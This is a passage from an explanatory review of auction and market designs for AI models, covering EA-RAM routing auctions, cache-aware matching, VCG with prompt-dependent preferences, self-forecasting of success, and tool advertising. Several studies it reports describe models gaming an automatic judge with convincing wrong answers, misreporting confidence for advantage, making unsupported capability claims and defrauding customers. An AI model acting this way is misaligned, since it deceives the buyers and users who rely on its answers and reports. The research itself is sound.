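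They also tested the simpler version on questions from a reading-comprehension dataset. One seller doubled its data with sentences that a small language model, Llama 3.2-1B, had written to imitate the real ones. Its penalty rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011 when each seller had 500 sentences, and from 0.00003 to 0.0005 when each had 2,500. Fake flower photographs from an image generator also raised the penalty. The standard comparisons caught these fakes too, and a seller could now make better ones with far more capable models.

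This method is hard to combine with the auction. It needs data from at least three sellers, while the auction buys from one, so the company would have to pay some losing bidders for data too. It also assumes that all the data come from the same source. Labs A and B differ in noise, so comparing B with several noisier labs could penalise it for being more precise. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) covers organisations that share data without payment. It lists invented and filtered data as open problems and does not settle whether statistical checks could keep participants honest.

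## Choosing among language models that predict their own success

Language models differ widely in price and skill. A small model can answer most everyday questions at a fraction of a large model's price, while a hard programming task may need the best model available. A router is a program that picks a model for each query. To pick well, it needs to estimate how likely each model is to succeed before running any of them.

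Most routers make this estimate centrally, from records of how each model did on past queries. Chen and colleagues, whose auction for language models pays according to an automatic evaluator, see two problems with this. The buyer bears the loss from a wrong answer but knows less about each model than the company that runs it (the provider), and the buyer has to test every new model and retrain the router. Their Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism (EA-RAM) has each provider predict its own model's success and submit a bid.

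### Bidding for a query

The buyer sends the query to every provider. Each provider reports a cost and the probability that the buyer will accept its model's answer. The rest follows SingleTask, the rule for a worker who may fail, except that an automatic judge's verdict replaces the true result. The winner receives V − H if the judge accepts its answer and pays H if the judge rejects it, where V is the value of a right answer and H is the best surplus available without the winner.

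Chen and colleagues simulate five providers competing for a query worth 20, with amounts read here as pence.

| Provider | Cost | Chance of a right answer | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0p | 38% | −1.45p |
| B | 10.0p | 50% | 0.00p |
| C | 12.0p | 73% | 2.62p |
| D | 12.8p | 88% | 4.81p |
| E | 13.8p | 95% | 5.25p |

If the judge makes no mistakes, E wins. It receives 15.19p when its answer is right and pays 4.81p when it is wrong, for an expected net payment of 14.24p. Subtracting its cost of 13.8p leaves an expected profit of 0.44p, the gap between the two best surpluses.

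That small profit comes with a large risk. E gains 1.39p about 20 times in 21 and loses 18.61p the other time. Over 100 such queries, E has about a one in five chance of losing money overall, but over 10,000 a loss is very unlikely. Chen and colleagues assume that providers are risk-neutral because they answer so many queries, and suggest each provider keep a reserve from which the buyer can collect the fines.

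### When the judge makes mistakes

SingleTask treats three probabilities as one, but here they can differ: the chance p that an answer is right, the chance h that the judge accepts it, and the provider's own estimate g of h. A provider that wins expects a profit of Vg − c − H, where c is its cost, so by Vickrey's argument bidding Vg − c is a dominant strategy. Providers therefore honestly report how likely they think the judge is to accept the answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

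The simulation shows what this can cost. Each provider's chance of success depends on the gap between its model's ability and the difficulty of the query:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The gap is 3 for E and 0 for B. Chen and colleagues represent the judge's error as a number added to this gap. Suppose a lenient judge adds 2 for every provider, and the providers know this.

| Provider | Chance the judge accepts | Bid | True surplus |
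|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 7.35p | −1.45p |
| B | 88% | 7.62p | 0.00p |
| C | 95% | 7.05p | 2.62p |
| D | 98% | 6.84p | 4.81p |
| E | 99% | 6.07p | 5.25p |

B wins because the judge's leniency helps a weak, cheap model more than a strong one whose answers the judge would have accepted anyway. The surplus falls from 5.25p to zero, and the buyer pays B 10.26p on average for an answer worth 10p.

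Under SingleTask the buyer always gains H. Here the buyer gains H + V(p − h) on average, which falls as the judge accepts more wrong answers. Chen and colleagues prove that the buyer doesn't lose on average if the judge accepts answers no more often than they are right, or if H is large enough on average to offset the judge's errors.

Errors do less damage in this market when they are as likely to be harsh as lenient. If their standard deviation is 2, E's chance of acceptance falls to about 87 per cent and D's to about 78 per cent. E still wins, with a bid of 3.6p against 2.7p.

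There is also a general limit on the loss of surplus:

loss ≤ 2 × V × L × (judge's error + providers' error)

Both errors are typical sizes (root mean squares) on the ability scale, and the providers' error measures how far they misjudge the judge. L is the steepest slope of the curve that turns the gap into a probability, which is one quarter here, so the limit on the loss is 10p for each unit of error. For the lenient judge the limit is 20p, the full value of the query, although the actual loss was 5.25p. To guarantee a loss below 1p, the errors must sum to less than 0.1, and an error of 0.1 changes an even chance by only 2.5 percentage points. When the two errors are in opposite directions, only the larger one counts.

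In the simulations, providers that allowed for the judge's errors lost little surplus as those errors grew, while providers that ignored them lost much more. But Chen and colleagues concede that a provider may tune its model to satisfy the judge instead of the user. Suppose the judge is accurate for everyone except A, which has learned to make wrong answers convincing. If 75 per cent of A's answers are accepted as a result, A bids 6p, beats E and makes 0.75p on average, while the buyer loses 2.20p.

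### What rivals' bids reveal

The proof of honesty also requires that a provider would learn nothing new from rivals' bids about how the judge will treat its own answer. This is doubtful when everyone bids on the same query. If E learned that the others had all bid low, it might conclude that the query was harder than it looked. E is also most likely to win when the others bid low, so it would tend to win queries whose difficulty it had underestimated.

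Chen and colleagues show that if learning the rivals' bids would change a provider's estimate by at most δ, a false bid can earn the provider at most V × δ extra on average. A shift of five percentage points allows a gain of up to 1p on a query worth 20p. That is a small share of the query's value but more than twice E's expected profit, so the guarantee is weak when two providers are nearly equal.

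### Tests on older models

RouterBench is a collection of answers that 11 language models gave to the same questions, with the cost of each answer. Chen and colleagues used questions from six sets and compared EA-RAM with five existing routers. They measured the best accuracy each router could reach at each level of spending, then averaged this over a common range of costs. Among the existing routers, EmbedLLM, which predicts each model's accuracy centrally, did best on every set except arithmetic, where FrugalGPT did best.

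| Questions | Best existing router | EA-RAM | EA-RAM with extra provider information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (MBPP) | 77.5% | 80.5% | 82.1% |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 65.6% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 89.9% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 89.6% | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 78.3% | 78.5% | 78.9% |
| Pronouns (WinoGrande) | 79.2% | 79.4% | 81.3% |

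EA-RAM came first on all six, but by half a point or less on four of them. The last column also uses each model's record on the ten most similar training questions, weighted at 20 per cent. In a separate test on arithmetic and programming, Chen and colleagues mixed the verdicts of a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, into the judge's decision. EA-RAM lost less surplus than the other methods at every mixing proportion.

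In these tests, Chen and colleagues trained a small neural network to stand in for each provider and predict when that provider's model would be right. With honest bids, the auction picks the same model as a central router that uses the same networks, so the gains in accuracy come from the networks and not from the payments. No company bid, so the tests don't show how providers would bid for profit. The models are also old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-70B, and the gaps in price and skill between them may not resemble those between current models.

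The auction does save the buyer work. Its computing time stayed at about 0.04 seconds per run as the number of models rose from 3 to 11, while EmbedLLM's rose from 0.12 to 0.38 seconds, not counting retraining. But every provider sees every query, including the ones it doesn't win, which is a problem if the query is confidential.

### When a model already has the conversation in memory

EA-RAM treats each query separately, but in a long conversation the cost of the next answer depends on which model gave the last one. A model can store its intermediate calculations on text it has already processed in a KV cache, and process only the new text. Suppose a provider charges £3 per million tokens of new text, 30p per million for cached text and £15 per million for text the model writes. A 500-token reply in a conversation of 10,000 tokens costs 3.75p if none of the conversation is cached, but 1.32p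 if 9,000 of those tokens are.

*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds this saving into an auction that assigns many queries at once. A central program, the proxy, predicts the value and cost of each pairing of a query and a model, then chooses the matching with the highest total surplus. In this example, two clients each have one query, and two models can each take one.

| | Surplus with model X | Surplus with model Y |
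|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 8p | 7p |
| Client 2 | 6p | 2p |

Sending client 1 to its best model gives a total of 10p, while the other matching gives 13p. Each client then pays the cost of its own query plus any loss its presence causes the others. Client 2 pays 1p above cost, because client 1 would have had model X if client 2 were absent. Client 1 pays only the cost, because client 2 gets model X whether or not client 1 is present.

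This is a VCG mechanism, so clients do best by honestly reporting what an answer is worth to them. Liu and colleagues prove nothing similar for providers. They assume that providers' stated costs are accurate because the proxy counts the tokens, and the proxy learns quality from past answers. But a provider's price per token may differ from its cost. In the example with the 10,000-token conversation, a provider that held the cache could raise its charge by up to 2.43p before an equally good rival with the same list prices became cheaper.

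The savings depend on the type of query. With three small open models on CoQA, a set of multi-turn conversations, IEMAS had 80 per cent of the input in the cache, compared with 53 per cent for the best alternative, and cost 27 per cent less than the cheapest alternative. (The paper's headline figure of 35 per cent compares IEMAS with a router that was not the cheapest.) IEMAS cost 16 per cent less than the cheapest alternative on multi-step questions, but 3 per cent more on a set of longer conversations.

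### Whose preferences a bid expresses

VCG assumes that each bidder has definite preferences, but a language model can rank the same two outcomes differently under different prompts. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), argues that VCG therefore fails for language-model agents. According to Guo's theorem, whatever the payments, some choice of prompts gives at least one agent a reason to misreport.

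In the proof, an agent receives a prompt under which it prefers outcome a to outcome b, but it reports the preferences it would have had under another prompt. Suppose the agent values a at 5 and b at 3 under the prompt it received, and would have valued a at 2 and b at 6 under the other prompt. The other participants together value a at 10 and b at 7.

| Agent's report | Outcome | Charge under VCG | Profit under VCG | Charge in Guo's proof | Profit in Guo's proof |
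|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | a | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| From the other prompt | b | 3 | 0 | −3 | 6 |

VCG charges the agent the 3 that the others lose when the outcome changes from a to b. Guo's formula has the opposite sign, so the agent receives 3 for making the others worse off. The agent gains from the lie only because of this reversal, and with the correct sign it never would. The proof holds the agent's prompt fixed, so the agent has a single set of preferences when it bids and the usual argument for honesty applies.

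In a routing auction, the bidder is the company that owns the model. It collects the payments and bears the fines, and its wish for profit doesn't change with the prompt. If a badly worded prompt makes the company's software bid 8p on a query with a surplus of 5p, the company has made a mistake and bears any loss. A model that bid on its own account would be a harder case. VCG would still reward it for honestly reporting whatever the prompt had led it to prefer, but it would be less clear why anyone should want to satisfy that preference.

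A provider may also gain by misreporting to its own bidding software, because the software's objective can differ from the provider's. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) analyses this problem for people who bid through a proxy. For example, if the software always bid 10 per cent below its instructions, a provider with a surplus of 5.25p would report 5.83p so that the software bid about 5.25p.

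Guo's proposed remedy is useful for a different reason. It helps bidders that calculate badly, and bad calculation seems to be the larger problem. In an obviously strategy-proof mechanism, the worst result of acting honestly at each step is at least as good as the best result of deviating. EA-RAM could work this way if the buyer announced a rising fee for the right to answer and each provider dropped out when the fee reached its surplus. A provider would not have to reason about its rivals, because it could always leave before the fee became too high. Guo estimates that GPT-4 departs from honest play in such mechanisms up to 16 per cent of the time. About 14 points of that come from errors in simple games, and only 2 from prompts that reverse its preferences.

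Some models follow the theory much more closely than others. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 trials of a VCG-style auction with each of two models. One bid its exact value every time, while the other did so only once, though its bids were usually close. The auction still chose the best allocation in every trial. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents tend to be truthful when the rules reward it, but how strongly depends on the model and the prompt.

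### How well models forecast their own success

EA-RAM helps only if providers can predict which queries their models will get right. The simplest method is to ask the model, but models tend to be too optimistic. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks, with another copy of each model estimating the chance of success. The last column of the table shows how often a forecast made before the attempt was higher for a task the model went on to solve than for one it failed. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

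| Model | Average forecast after the attempt | Actual success | Solved task ranked above failed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 64% |

A provider can correct the first kind of error. If its records show that a model claiming 73 per cent succeeds only 35 per cent of the time, it can bid 35. Kaddour and colleagues found that such an adjustment removed nearly all of the average error in GPT's forecasts. EA-RAM also gives the provider a reason to make the correction. Suppose a query is worth 20p, and the cost and H are 5p each. A provider that bids 73 per cent expects to make 4.6p but loses 3p on average.

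The weak ranking in the last column is harder to fix. If a provider can say only that its model solves about a third of such tasks, it bids the same on every query, and the auction can't send each query to the model that suits it. Comparing the models' predictions wouldn't tell the buyer much either. Before the attempts, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87 per cent of the tasks, and only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right.

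In an earlier experiment, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models nine contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for solving a programming task and cost $1 for failing. Each model could solve half of the tasks it saw, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could fulfill would earn 50 cents per contract offered. The models' choices were consistent with their own forecasts of success, but those forecasts were too high. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned more as they saw their failures, mainly because they turned down more contracts. They became only a little better at telling which tasks they could solve.

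In a later study of agents that carry out tasks in an environment, *EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026), eight models generally expected near-complete success beforehand and still overestimated their results at the end. More encouragingly, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found that training a weak agent on the outcomes of its attempts made its confidence a reliable early signal of success.

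*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that frontier models' predictions of their own behaviour were about as accurate when applied to smaller models, which casts doubt on the idea that a model has private knowledge of itself. If the same is true of predicting success on particular queries, a provider's advantage over the buyer comes from its records, and a buyer with similar records could predict success just as well.

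Some designs try to limit the effect of bad forecasts by changing how they choose a model. *Agora* (2026) calculates each agent's bid by raising its calibrated confidence to a power of at most 1 and subtracting a weighted cost. With a power of one half, the difference between 95 and 99 per cent confidence adds only 2 points to the bid, while the difference between 50 and 60 adds nearly 7, so small errors near the top matter less. But a buyer could not combine this ranking with EA-RAM's payments and keep providers honest, because those payments reward every percentage point equally. The same problem arose earlier with the buyer who valued a chance p at p²V.

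Incentives distort forecasts even when a model has been given the correct probability. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a model repeatedly states its confidence and a user decides each time whether to delegate a task to it. The experimenters told the model its true chance of success, but it still misreported when that was to its advantage. The distortion eliminated 68 per cent of the gains from delegating. Information missing from the reports accounted for 71 per cent of that loss, and even a user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated could not have recovered that part.

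### Quality claims that cost nothing

Many markets for AI agents have no payments like EA-RAM's. Agents advertise what they can do, and *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) points out that under current protocols an agent either lists a skill or doesn't, however reliable it is. Errors compound when agents hire one another. If three agents in a chain are each right 85 per cent of the time, the final answer is right about 61 per cent of the time.

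*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested such claims in a market of real tools. Ten data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram competed to answer questions about details such as a product's price or an account's follower count. A language model wrote each tool's description and was told only to get the tool chosen more often. Buying agents saw only the descriptions, and all tools cost the same. Tang and colleagues had already run every tool on every target, so they knew which ones could answer each question.

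Over 19 rounds of rewriting, all five seller models made more and more claims in their descriptions. Four of them mostly added claims that their evidence supported, and the buyers did about as well as before. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the seller, the sample output it had seen did not support about half of its claims, and the descriptions became nearly identical. Buyers then mostly picked whichever tool came first in the list. Their success on Amazon questions fell from 89 per cent to about 30, close to the 28 per cent that random choice would give, and they chose the best tool 11 per cent of the time, down from 63.

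Adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools return made the exaggeration mild again. However, the seller's owner writes those instructions and has no reason to include the sentence when false claims bring in business. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market in which a seller earns $4 on an honest high-quality product, $1 on an honest low-quality one and $6 by passing off low quality as high. The deceived buyer loses $4. An average fine of more than $2 per false listing would make honestly selling high quality the seller's best choice.

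Without such a penalty, experience doesn't necessarily protect buyers. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied agents that sold expert services to customers who knew less than they did. In single trades where sellers had no liability, the market broke down because sellers often set prices at which customers could expect to lose. In repeated trades, prices fell and customers came back, but sellers defrauded them widely because customers looked mainly at price.

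Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms publish, next to each tool's description, records of what the tool returned. A platform with these records could also charge a tool's owner whenever a buyer chose the tool for information listed in its description that the tool didn't return.
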